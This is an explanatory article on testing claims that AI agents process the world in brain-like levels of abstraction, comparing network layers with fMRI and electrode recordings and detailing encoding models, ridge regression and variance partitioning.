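# Testing brain-inspired hierarchies of abstraction in AI agents against neural and behavioural data

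## What a hierarchy of abstraction is, in brains and in agents

A hierarchy of abstraction is an ordering of processing stages in which later stages drop detail and keep what matters for longer-term or more general purposes. Neuroscientists have described the brain this way since the 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel proposed that the visual system builds complex responses out of simpler ones. AI developers have borrowed the idea, and some say that their agents (systems that observe an environment and choose actions in it) process the world in levels much as a brain does. Testing this claim means comparing an agent's internal processing with brain recordings, and its behaviour with that of people or animals.

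Researchers can compare a person and an agent playing the same video game. In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, researchers scanned people's brains while they played arcade games and modelled the scans with the internal activity of three game-playing networks. *Advances in deep reinforcement learning enable better predictions of human behavior* applies the same kind of network to human behaviour in continuous tasks.

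Suppose a person and an AI agent both play Space Invaders, in which a cannon at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of descending aliens. The person sees light and dark patches, which make up shapes, which make up aliens and bombs. She remembers that the aliens sped up a moment ago. She knows that a falling bomb matters more than an easy target, and she may have decided to clear the outer columns first. The agent receives the same pixels, presses the same buttons and may well score higher. The claim that both have levels could be about what each stage detects, how much of the past it takes in, which rules govern a response, or how button presses group into longer units. An agent can have one of these kinds of level without the others.

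### Agents, networks and layers

Most of the agents in such comparisons are artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. A unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a nonlinear function of the sum. Training a network means adjusting these weights. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Researchers compare activations with brain recordings because a unit's output is roughly analogous to a neuron's firing rate.

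In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sometimes receives a reward, and learns by trial and error which policy (way of choosing actions in each situation) earns the most over time. In supervised learning, by contrast, the trainer supplies the right answer for every example. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, trace the modern combination of reinforcement learning with many-layered networks to the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play classic Atari games in 2013. Q is the usual symbol for the total future reward that an action should bring. From each screen, the network estimates this value for every button, and the agent mostly presses the button with the highest estimate. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between that estimate and the reward received plus the network's estimate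 for the next screen.

*Rastermap* tests a method of displaying neural activity on a later variant. This variant processes the picture with three convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, and one further layer. Another stage then computes the values. The input is a stack of four successive frames, because a single frame cannot show which way a bomb is moving. The network receives no other information about the past.

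A language model is a much larger network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program gives it a written description of a situation, carries out the action it writes, and returns the result as more text. Such an agent can write out a plan before it acts, which a DQN cannot do.

### What brain recordings measure

Neuroscientists divide the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas such as primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for signals from the eyes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in these areas indirectly, through the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, which changes as active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood. The scanner records this signal in small blocks of tissue called voxels. *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows* (Lerner, Honey and colleagues,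 2011) used fairly typical settings, with voxels about three millimetres across and one scan every 1.5 seconds, and allowed about five seconds for the blood to respond. A voxel of that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. fMRI covers the whole brain in living people, but it blurs together the many keypresses a player can make in five seconds.

Electrodes inside the brain record spikes, the brief electrical pulses of individual neurons, with millisecond timing. They reach only a few sites at once, and most such recordings come from animals. Surgeons sometimes lay grids of electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, where each contact records the summed activity of many cells. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. It also has millisecond timing, but it locates activity only roughly.

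### Feature depth

Feature depth concerns what each stage of a hierarchy responds to. Hubel and Wiesel found some cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to simple patterns and others that responded to more complex ones. They suggested that the second group took its input from the first.

The best-known chart of the visual hierarchy comes from Felleman and Van Essen (1991), *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, which collated 305 reported connections among 32 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex. It sorted the areas into ten levels according to the depth in the cortical tissue at which connections begin and end, though about a tenth of the pathways did not fit cleanly. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, explain why the chart is not a flow diagram from simple features to complex ones, as people often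 read it. Hundreds of thousands of arrangements break the sorting rule only six times, the minimum possible, and only V1 and its neighbour V2 keep the same level in all of them. The chart is also a poor guide to when areas begin to respond to a picture, and counting connection steps from the eye does much better. A claim that an agent matches "the visual hierarchy" therefore has to specify whether the areas are ordered by the depth of their connections, by the number of steps from the eye, or by what their neurons respond to.

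Artificial networks can have a similar hierarchy. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 683 categories of everyday objects. Units in the first layer responded to oriented edges and patches of colour, while units in later layers responded to larger regions of the image and to complex forms. In a game-playing agent with feature depth, early layers would respond to edges, later layers to aliens, and still later layers perhaps to something like "a bomb is about to land here".

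### Timescale

A stage's timescale is how much of the past affects its current activity. One way to measure it is to scramble a stimulus and see which areas' responses change. In *A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (2008), Hasson and colleagues showed people silent films forwards, backwards and cut into shuffled pieces. Early visual areas responded just as reliably whatever the order. Responses in some higher areas depended on roughly the previous 12 seconds of film, and in others on about the previous 36 seconds.

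Lerner and colleagues repeated the exercise with a seven-minute spoken story, shuffled by word (0.7 seconds on average), by sentence (7.7 seconds) or by paragraph (38 seconds). For each voxel, they measured how similar each listener's signal over time was to the other listeners'. In early auditory cortex, responses were similar across listeners for every version. In some parietal and frontal areas, they were similar only when whole paragraphs came in a meaningful order.

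Electrodes reveal a related ordering even when nothing is happening. In *A hierarchy of intrinsic timescales across primate cortex* (2014), Murray and colleagues took spike recordings from monkeys waiting for a trial to begin. They measured how strongly a neuron's activity at one moment predicted its activity a little later. Across a time lag t, the correlation follows

R(t) = A[exp(−t/τ) + B],

where A sets the overall size, B captures slow drifts that outlast the waiting period, and τ is the timescale, the time in which the decaying part falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value. In the motion-sensitive visual area MT, τ came to 64 and 77 milliseconds in two sets of recordings. In anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, it ranged from 257 to 340 milliseconds. The order has held up well: *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective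 attention* cites the same progression in spikes, surface electrodes and fMRI. These figures are about a hundred times shorter than the windows in the film study, though, so the two kinds of experiment agree on an order of areas while measuring different quantities.

An agent can have levels of this kind only if some of its stages take in more of the past than others. A standard DQN takes in only four frames, so it cannot have levels that reach further back. A recurrent network can, because its connections loop back and let earlier inputs affect later processing. A language model can too, because it processes the preceding text along with the newest word.

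### Control

Control concerns which rule determines what to do next. Etienne Koechlin and colleagues distinguished three levels of it in 2003, and a review, *The prefrontal cortex*, illustrates them with a doorbell. At home, a person who hears the bell opens the door, which is a direct link from stimulus to response. At a friend's house, the same person doesn't answer the bell because the context has changed. If the friend asked earlier for someone to let the plumber in, that one past event overrides the context, and the person opens the door.

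Koechlin's group found that higher levels engaged regions further forward on the outer side of the frontal lobe. In their statistical model of the scans, influence also ran from front to back. *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* calls this indirect evidence for a hierarchy, because the direction of influence is inferred from a model fitted to slow blood signals.

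Later work has revised the simple back-to-front ordering. In *Frontal Cortex and the Hierarchical Control of Behavior* (2018), Badre and Nee concluded that the evidence supports neither a uniform frontal region nor a single gradient of abstraction, and proposed several interacting networks instead. Badre (2024), in *What Is the Nature of the Hierarchical Organization of Lateral Prefrontal Cortex?*, still finds good support for some front-to-back ordering. An analysis pooling 14,371 scanning studies found that this axis accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in which other regions become active together with a given frontal location. But Badre places the top of the hierarchy in the middle of the region, in mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and no longer at the front tip. In macaques this middle part has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming connections, and in human scans it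 appears to influence the areas both in front of it and behind it.

*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* reports that experiments on rules still tend to place the top of the frontal hierarchy at the tip of the frontal lobe, while studies of connections give inconsistent results. Some researchers, including John Duncan, doubt that this part of the cortex has any systematic internal order. Any claim that an agent's top layer resembles "the top of the frontal hierarchy" is subject to all of this uncertainty.

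Badre defines a policy as more abstract the more conditions it has, and this definition applies to agents more easily than the anatomy does. "Press fire when an alien is overhead" has one condition. A rule about when to follow that rule is more abstract, and might be needed in a round where hitting certain aliens loses points. For a language-model agent, an instruction at the start of a session not to alter a certain folder works similarly, because it changes how the agent should respond to a later request.

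### Action structure

Action structure concerns how single acts group into longer ones. Keypresses, for example, group into a subgoal, an intermediate target that organises a stretch of behaviour, and subgoals group into a plan. Badre gives the example of an artificial agent on a grid, whose moves can be summarised by a route's start and end points. Control and action structure often occur together, but one can be complex while the other is simple. The doorbell cases differ in their rules, yet each ends in a single decision about a door, whereas a pianist playing a scale strings together dozens of acts under one rule.

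The brain evidence here is thinner. In sequence experiments that Badre reviews, activity at the front tip of the frontal lobe rose towards the end of a sequence, and magnetic stimulation there disrupted performance at the end. That region seems to track progress through the sequence as a whole. A model by Michael Frank and Randall O'Reilly assigns different levels of a task to parallel loops between the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. One loop might keep track of the goal of making a sandwich while another handles slicing the bread. Badre describes the support for these nested loops as initial.

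A DQN chooses its action separately at every step, and nothing in its design holds a subgoal. Its play can still look organised because the value it estimates for each action reflects rewards many steps ahead. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, a well-trained agent may surface in time without any activation that represents "go up for air". Designers who want explicit levels use hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy picks a target and another chooses the actions to reach it. A language-model agent may write itself a list of steps, but it won't necessarily follow them.

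### Design choices and findings

"Brain-inspired" can describe what someone built into an agent or what someone found in it after training. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, has a slow part and a fast part because its design drew on the finding that some brain areas work more slowly than others. The two parts would be there whatever brain recordings looked like, so their presence is not evidence that the agent works like a brain, or even that the trained agent uses them as intended.

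Differences in timescale can be built into a model or emerge in it. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a group that trained a language model with several timescales built in, then tested whether its features could reproduce the brain's timescale order in predicted fMRI responses to a story. The group chose the timescales, but how well the model predicted the brain still had to be tested. In *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, researchers gave every layer of a network the same mixture of time constants, and longer windows still emerged in the later layers. This result is more informative because the researchers didn't assign a different speed to each layer, although it still depended on other constraints they chose.

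A single result can also be partly built in and partly learned. In a convolutional network, the architecture makes later units cover a larger part of the image, because each layer pools over the one before. What those units respond to within that larger area depends on training.

Cichy and colleagues found that training can change how a network's layers line up with the timing of brain activity, even when the layers and their sequence stay the same. They recorded MEG from 15 people looking at 118 photographs and, for each layer of an eight-layer network, found when its way of grouping the images best resembled the brain's. After training on real object categories, later layers tended to peak later (a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time). With random weights, the network still resembled the brain signals to some degree, but the order reversed (−0.6). Training on the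 same training photographs with randomly assigned labels produced no consistent order.

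## Turning a claimed hierarchy into predictions that data could refute

Cichy and colleagues' comparison was informative because it could have gone against them. If the network with random weights had shown the same order as the trained one, training could not have explained the match. The claim "this agent processes the game in levels, as the brain does" cannot be tested in this way until whoever makes it specifies which kind of level they mean and which result would prove them wrong.

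A test also needs a flat rival: a model without the claimed hierarchy but otherwise as similar as possible, with the same inputs, the same training and about as many adjustable weights. A prediction supports the hierarchy only if the rival makes a different one. For a game-playing agent, the four senses of hierarchy lead to these predictions:

| Sense of hierarchy | Claim about the agent | Prediction for brain recordings | Prediction for behaviour | What a flat rival predicts |
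|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature depth | Later layers respond to aliens and threats, using the edges and patches that earlier layers detect | Early layers best predict V1, and later layers best predict areas further along the visual system | Play survives a change of colours or textures, because choices depend on objects | Separate branches, one for each area, predict all the areas just as well; play breaks down when surface details change |
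| Timescale | Later layers hold on to events for longer | Shuffling short stretches of a recorded game alters activity in late layers and slow areas, but hardly in early layers and fast areas | Choices depend on events many seconds old | Shuffling alters every layer to the same degree; choices can still depend on old events |
| Control | One stage holds the context and selects the rule that another stage applies | Areas that hold the context influence areas that select the response more than the reverse | A change of context changes many responses at once, without new practice | Activity rises across one network whenever the task gets harder; each pairing of context and stimulus needs its own practice |
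| Action structure | One stage sets a subgoal and another chooses the keypresses that reach it | Some activity persists through a subgoal, whichever keys the player presses, and changes when the subgoal is complete | Pauses fall between subgoals, and a blocked player finds another route to the same target | Activity follows the value of the next keypress; pauses fall wherever the next choice is hard |

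Each rival model is flat in only one respect. For timescale, the rival is a recurrent network whose layers all have the same memory span, though they may well have feature depth. Both this network and the hierarchical agent can react to something that happened twenty seconds ago, so researchers can distinguish them on timescale only by comparing layers, not from behaviour alone.

### When the flat rival predicts the same thing

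Researchers have long tested predictions about feature depth, and the results show how a prediction can come true without supporting the claim. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven, 2014) assigned each of 25,915 voxels to whichever of a network's eight layers best predicted its activity. Voxels assigned to early layers lay mostly in early visual areas, and those assigned to late layers lay mostly in later areas. One interpretation is that a model must process images hierarchically to predict activity in the visual system well.

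St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, tested that reading against a non-hierarchical alternative. They trained networks to predict voxel responses directly, using fMRI data from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Most earlier work had used networks trained to name objects. One network had a single trunk of layers shared by V1, V2, V3 and V4. The other had a separate branch for each area, with no connections between branches. Each voxel's prediction could draw on any layer, so both networks could represent the areas as a hierarchy if that improved prediction.

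They also split "hierarchy" into three properties. In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more successive processing steps than earlier ones. In an entailment hierarchy, whatever a model needs for V4 includes what it needs for V1, but the reverse does not hold. In an integration hierarchy, later areas pool over a larger part of the image.

The two networks predicted brain activity almost equally well in V1 to V3, while in V4 the branched network did better on 68 per cent of voxels. That network had more adjustable weights, but when the researchers matched the networks' capacity, neither had a clear advantage. Both networks also learned to pool over larger parts of the image from V1 to V4. Prediction accuracy and growing pooling areas therefore cannot distinguish a hierarchy from its rival.

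The networks differed internally. In the single-trunk network, the share of the prediction that depended on the bottom half of the layers fell from roughly 60 per cent in V1 to roughly 30 per cent in V4. In the branched network, it stayed near 75 per cent for V1 to V3 and exceeded 90 per cent for V4. To test entailment, the researchers froze the layers trained for one area and fitted only a new final stage for another, then scored the pattern of successes and failures from 0 (no entailment) to 1 (strict entailment). The single-trunk network scored 0.9 and the branched network 0.3. Only one of the two accurate models therefore showed a layer-area ordering. St-Yves and colleagues attribute the ordering to the trunk, which forces representations that need a wide view of the image into deeper layers.

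Inactivating V1 does distinguish the two. If the brain were wired like the branched network, removing V1 would leave V2, V3 and V4 unaffected, but inactivating it in real brains greatly reduces activity in all three. This rules out the branched network as an account of the wiring, which 213,000 trials of passive scanning could not do.

The control row has a similar problem, because higher-level rules are usually harder. The hierarchy predicts that regions high in the frontal lobe's ordering become more active when a task needs a higher-level rule, but the flat rival predicts the same rise from difficulty. *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations* describes a set of frontal and parietal regions whose activity rises with many kinds of difficulty, including extra subgoals, heavier memory load and switching between tasks. The experiment in *The hierarchical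 organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* was designed to deal with this. Its test of the highest level of control included both the easiest and the hardest condition, and the front of the frontal lobe was active in each, which difficulty alone would not explain.

Data from patients can mislead in the same way. One study reported that damage affecting lower levels of control also impaired higher-level tasks, but not the reverse. *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* gives the simpler explanation that the higher-level tasks contained the lower-level ones, so a patient who could not match a colour to a button would fail both kinds of task even if the brain had no hierarchy.

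### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who describes an agent as organised like a brain may be making any of four claims, and data that support one may be irrelevant to another.

The weakest claim is that the agent's activations predict brain activity. Testing it requires brain recordings, an exact record of what each person saw, and some data held back from fitting. Many different models pass this test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with fMRI from ten people watching three-second clips. In most visual areas, several models scored within the margin of error of the best one, although the leading models differed in architecture, training data and objective. By one measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did. Höfling and colleagues conclude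 that such scores may be enough for choosing a tool to predict neural responses, but that a claim of shared computation needs a stronger basis. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes the danger as replacing one black box, the brain, with another of similar complexity.

A stronger claim is that the agent's layers follow the same order as the brain's areas. Testing this requires recordings from several areas in the same people under the same conditions, and an order of areas fixed in advance. In a 2016 preprint, *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy and colleagues also compared their network with fMRI. Low layers matched only areas at the back of the brain, while matches to high layers reached further forward. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found something similar in people playing video games, in *Brain alignment of reasoning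 and action representations from vision-language and action models*. In two 28-layer models, the layer that best matched visual areas was 4 or 7, and the layers that best matched motor and prefrontal areas were 18 to 21. They present these peaks as descriptive and do not claim a strict progression from area to area. Skill at a task does not guarantee the ordering either. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) compared 29 image-recognition networks and found that those better at recognising images tended to correspond less well to the brain's hierarchy.

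A still stronger claim is that agent and brain compute the same thing in the same steps. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, devised a test that is hard to pass by correlation alone. They reasoned that if a layer corresponds to a brain area, then replacing the layer's activations with a linear mapping of that area's activity should still lead the network to the right answer. In two fMRI datasets, activity from every visual area, including V1, worked best when fed into late layers. Recordings from monkeys gave the same result for V4 and for inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object recognition. When Sexton and Love applied a standard correlation analysis to the same monkey data, they found the familiar order, with early layers matching early areas and late layers matching late areas. Layers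 can therefore match areas in the usual analysis without playing the same part in the computation.

The monkey data, divided into 10-millisecond steps, suggested why. Sexton and Love used Granger causality, which measures whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. In raw firing, V4 led IT, as expected if processing ran through a simple sequence of stages. For information about what the object was, IT led V4. They infer that IT sends category information back to earlier areas, which a purely feedforward network cannot do. A claim that a network and the brain go through the same steps therefore needs recordings with fine timing, and ideally an intervention.

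Testing a hierarchy claimed for an agent also requires a task in which its steps take place. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave language models the game states that human players had seen and recorded the models' activations before the models produced any output. Cutting the history of observations to a tenth of its length hardly changed how well those activations predicted brain activity. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match concerns how the models represent the current state of the game and does not test learning or planning.

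The strongest claim is that an agent plays or reasons as it does because of its levels. Testing this requires an intervention on the agent, such as removing a level and measuring what the agent can no longer do, because brain recordings cannot settle it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, measured roughly how many independent directions the activity in each of their model's two parts varied along. After training on Sudoku, the number was about 90 for the slow part and 30 for the fast part, whereas both had been near 41 before training. Training therefore produced the difference, which resembles one between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence correlational and leave open whether the model needs this organisation. Conversely, an agent's levels could be essential to it without matching any brain area.

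Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, turned a similar separation into a decision rule for language models. The rule has four yes-or-no tests:

- whether the model predicts brain activity better than controls do;
- whether its pattern of matches across brain sites resembles the pattern between one brain and another;
- whether removing a candidate mechanism from the model's features spoils the matching predictions in particular;
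- whether the evidence comes close to the agreement between brains.

A comparison counts as alignment only if it passes all four, so a high prediction score cannot make up for a failure elsewhere. None of the language models passed any of them.

### Choosing the recording

Testing a claim about ordering requires recording many areas at once, which favours fMRI. Testing a claim about steps requires fine timing, which favours electrodes, or MEG if a rough location will do. Calcium imaging makes neurons glow as they become active, so a microscope can follow hundreds or thousands at once. It is slower than electrodes but faster than fMRI, covers only a limited patch of tissue and is used mostly in animals.

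Single-cell recordings matter most for testing claims about timescale. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* and *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* both describe neurons within one area that differ in how long their activity persists. An fMRI voxel averages over such neurons, so fMRI would show only the average even if an agent with fast and slow units in every layer matched the brain cell by cell.

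fMRI can sort brain areas by timescale in seconds before anyone tests the agent. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* used scans of 12 people watching intact and shuffled versions of a film to sort voxels into four levels of timescale. The agent's results cannot influence an ordering of areas made this way from people who never played the game.

A single brain scan can span dozens of game frames, so much of the detail in time is lost. In the game study by Oota and colleagues, the scanner took one measurement every two seconds, during which the game showed about 40 frames. They summarised each interval for their models with four frames from its last second and a half. In *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, the scanner was twice as fast, but the game updated 45 times a second, so each scan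 still covered some 44 frames.

Wang and colleagues motivate their model's slow and fast parts with two brain rhythms, theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and gamma waves (30 to 100). Testing a claim about either rhythm requires electrodes or MEG, because fMRI is too slow. Detecting a rhythm takes at least two samples per cycle, so a scan every two seconds cannot show anything faster than one cycle in four seconds. A theta wave at 6 cycles a second, for example, completes exactly 12 cycles between scans, so every scan would catch it at the same point and it would look like a flat line. A faster scanner would help little, because the blood response itself takes seconds.

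Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that the two parts of their model do not correspond to particular frequencies. Their design specifies only a ratio, with the slow part updating once for every fixed number of fast updates. An update has no length in milliseconds, so brain data could at most test which part is slower and by what ratio.

### Choosing the people and the task

Scanner time is expensive, so a study can scan either many people or a few people for many hours each. Momchil Tomov and colleagues scanned 32 people for just under an hour each while they played video games, and Botos's and Oota's groups both reused the data. In the study by St-Yves and colleagues, eight people each viewed photographs for 22,000 to 30,000 trials, which comes to 18 to 25 hours per person at three seconds a photograph.

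Long recordings matter because networks have so many features. In *Encoding neural representations*, the first layer of each agent supplied about 10,000 features, while a seven-minute session yielded about 425 scans. With so few scans, the fit depends heavily on how the weights are constrained, and training a network on the brain data themselves, as St-Yves and colleagues did, would be hopeless. But eight people are too few to show how much a result varies across a population, which matters more for games than for photographs because players adopt different strategies. A study therefore needs many hours of recording per person to test a claim about the detailed layout of one brain, and many people to test a claim about how people in general organise their play.

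Choosing the task is harder. When people watch passively, researchers can show everyone the same material more than once. In the video dataset that Höfling and colleagues used, each person saw the 102 test clips ten times, and averaging the repeats removed much of the noise. Repeats also allow a good estimate of the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the recordings. Shuffling experiments also depend on a shared sequence of events.

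Passive viewing, however, reveals little about control or action structure. Playing a game involves decisions, but each player then sees a different sequence of events. Botos and colleagues found noise ceilings difficult to estimate for this reason, and they caution that score differences between brain regions largely reflect differences in signal quality. Comparing two layers within one area is safer than comparing one layer's scores across areas.

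Active play also limits what the agent can do in the experiment. Researchers show the agent the screens that a person saw so that they can match its activations to that person's brain activity, which means the human makes the choices and the agent only watches. If the agent plays for itself, its game soon diverges from the human's and the two records no longer match. A partial solution would be to record a session of play and later show it to the same players. The difference between playing and watching would isolate what choosing adds, and everyone would see the same replay.

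### What to write down before looking at the data

- The sense of hierarchy at stake, the layers and brain areas involved, and the expected order of those areas with the reason for it.
- Which of the four claims the study is to support: prediction, order, same steps, or levels that do the work.
- The flat rival, with its size, inputs and training.
- One prediction on which the agent and the rival differ, and the smallest difference that would count.
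- The result that would lead to giving up the claim.
- The sampling rate of the recording, next to the speed of the process in question.
- What the agent receives as input, how much of the past that includes, and whether it acts or only watches.
- The rule for picking the best layer, applied to data other than those that give the final score. Oota and colleagues picked theirs on the same scores they reported, and they note that this makes the peak values slightly optimistic.

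## Measuring how well one layer matches one brain area

Any claim about the order of layers depends on the alignment score, which measures how well one layer's activations match the activity in one brain area. "Alignment" here does not refer to whether the agent's aims are good. Researchers compute the score in two main ways. An encoding model uses the layer's activations to predict the recording in each voxel. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far situations that produce similar activity in the layer also produce similar activity in the brain area. The two methods ignore different things, so they can give conflicting results for the same layer and area.

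### Fitting an encoding model

Oota et al. and Botos et al. fitted encoding models to the same scans of people playing video games, but they made different choices at almost every step.

First, the agent receives what the player saw, as game frames in Oota's study and as written descriptions in Botos's. The researchers then record the activations of one layer. With a language model, they also have to choose when to record, because the layer produces a new list of numbers for every word or word fragment the model reads or writes. Botos's group recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, while Oota's group let it answer and used the activations from the last step of the answer. This choice can greatly affect the score. For a model that writes out its reasoning, Oota and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.012 from the last word of the reasoning and 0.036 when they averaged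 over all of it.

Next, researchers usually reduce the number of features. Each layer in Oota's main models gives 3,584 numbers per scan. Principal component analysis replaces them with a smaller set of combinations that keeps as much of the variation as possible. Botos and colleagues kept a quarter as many components as they had training scans. They used the same number for nearly every model so that a model could not score higher simply by having more features. Oota's group tested the effect of size directly. Their vision-language model scored 0.029 without text instructions and still scored 0.021 when they cut its features to eight. EMPA, a program that infers a game's rules, scored 0.013 when they also summarised it in eight numbers.

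The delay of the blood signal varies across the brain, so researchers make several copies of the features, shift each by a different delay, and let the regression weight the copies separately for each voxel. Oota's group used delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, so the prediction for a scan 30 seconds into a run draws on the screens at 22, 24, 26 and 28 seconds. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) uses a teaching dataset in which models with such delays predicted better than models without them.

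The next step is the regression. Four copies of 3,584 features make 14,336 columns, but five training runs of 273 usable scans give only 1,365 rows. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit these data perfectly, and most of them would predict new data badly. Ridge regression solves the problem by penalising large weights:

b* = argmin over b of ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

Here y is one voxel's signal across the training scans, X holds the delayed features with one row per scan, b is the list of weights, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The first term measures the error of the fit, and the second measures the size of the weights. When λ is zero, the formula is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. Researchers try a range of values for λ and keep the one that gives the best predictions on training data left out of the fit.

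The regression is deliberately linear, so that a layer's score reflects only information already explicit in that layer. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* that a flexible non-linear regression could extract the objects in a picture from its raw pixels, and the pixels would then appear to match a brain area that responds to objects.

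The researchers then test the fitted weights on held-out scans. Neighbouring scans resemble one another whatever the player is doing, so a regression tested on scans scattered among its training scans could score well by interpolation. Oota's group fitted the weights on five scanner runs and tested them on the sixth, repeating this until they had tested on every run. Botos's group held out groups of game levels, which also tested whether the weights carried over to new layouts and rules. The same precaution applies to choosing λ. Oota's group chose it on a random tenth of the training data. If that tenth consisted of scattered scans, they probably chose too small a λ, which would have lowered their final scores.

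The score for a voxel is usually the Pearson correlation r between its predicted and recorded signal over the held-out scans, averaged over the voxels of an area. Some studies use

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

instead, where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the voxel's mean signal. A prediction that rises and falls at the right moments but by the wrong amount can have a high r and a poor R², and R² turns negative when the prediction does worse than the mean. To find out what chance alone would produce, Oota's group cut the scans into blocks of ten, shuffled the blocks 5,000 times and recomputed the score each time. Shuffling single scans would have destroyed the resemblance between neighbours and set the bar too low.

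Two choices that seem technical can change the result considerably. The first is prewhitening, which subtracts from each scan the part that the previous scan predicts. Without it, Oota's vision-language model, now with text instructions, led EMPA by 0.034. With it, the lead was between 0.006 and 0.009 at the five layers tested, about a fifth of the original margin. The second choice is which voxels to average. Over the whole cortex, the model without instructions scored 0.029, more than double EMPA's 0.013. Over voxels with a score above 0.05, the model scored 0.131 and EMPA 0.112. Selecting voxels by their score raises every average, and it raises the weaker model's average by a larger factor.

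### Button presses and other overlapping causes

A player who sees a bomb falling presses a key to dodge it. A layer whose activations reflect the bomb will therefore help predict activity in motor cortex, even if that activity reflects only the finger movement. Researchers control for this with nuisance regressors, extra columns in the regression that describe factors they want to rule out. Botos and colleagues added one column for each of the five keys, columns identifying the game and level, and two for the passage of time.

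Putting everything into one ridge regression creates a new difficulty. A few columns for keys and thousands of columns for a layer need different penalties, and a single λ can't suit both. Banded ridge regression gives each group of columns, or band, its own penalty:

b* = argmin over b of ‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

A band that does not help to predict left-out data receives a large λᵢ, which shrinks its weights almost to zero. Dupré la Tour and colleagues show this with scans of people watching short film clips. Labels for the objects and actions in the clips alone predicted activity even in early visual areas, because what appears in a film is correlated with how the picture moves. Once the regression also included a band describing motion, the labels predicted activity only in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies. The method can handle far more than two bands. In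 an experiment on active navigation, *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* fitted 16 features of interest alongside 28,101 others in 37 groups.

Oota's group notes that it did not include button presses, so it does not treat its scores in frontal and motor areas as direct evidence of motor planning.

Variance partitioning measures how much two sets of features overlap. It takes three regressions, one on set A, one on set B and one on both together:

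unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)
unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)
shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

Oota and colleagues applied this to UI-TARS, a model already fine-tuned to operate software. Set A came from asking the model for its next move and set B from asking it to analyse the scene step by step. Of what the joint regression explained, 82.4 per cent was shared, 25.6 per cent was unique to set A, and −8.2 per cent was unique to set B.

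The share of variance is negative because adding the features from the step-by-step analysis made the predictions for held-out scans worse, since extra columns bring noise as well as information. The features from the request for a move explained about 108 per cent as much variance on their own as both sets did together. This suggests that the step-by-step analysis added nothing this regression could use. Banded ridge would probably have brought the figure closer to zero, because it can suppress a redundant set.

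Variance partitioning also becomes unmanageable quickly. With m sets of features it yields 2ᵐ − 1 parts, which is 3 for two sets, 15 for four and more than four million for the 22 sets in one of the examples in Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Their alternative, the product measure, splits the prediction ŷ into the part ŷⱼ contributed by each set and assigns that set

R²ⱼ = Σ ŷⱼ(2y − ŷ) / Σ y²

with sums over scans and the signal y centred on zero. These shares add up exactly to the total R², though they too can be negative.

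Botos's group used a simpler method. They fitted all four bands together, then correlated the recording with the layer's part of the prediction alone. This test is less strict than unique variance, because the layer's part can still carry information that the keys also provide. A layer could therefore score above zero in motor cortex even if adding it to a regression on the keys improved nothing. Their main comparison between models is safer, because they used the same bands for every model and the gap between models remained when they left the extra bands out.

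### Comparing distances instead of fitting weights

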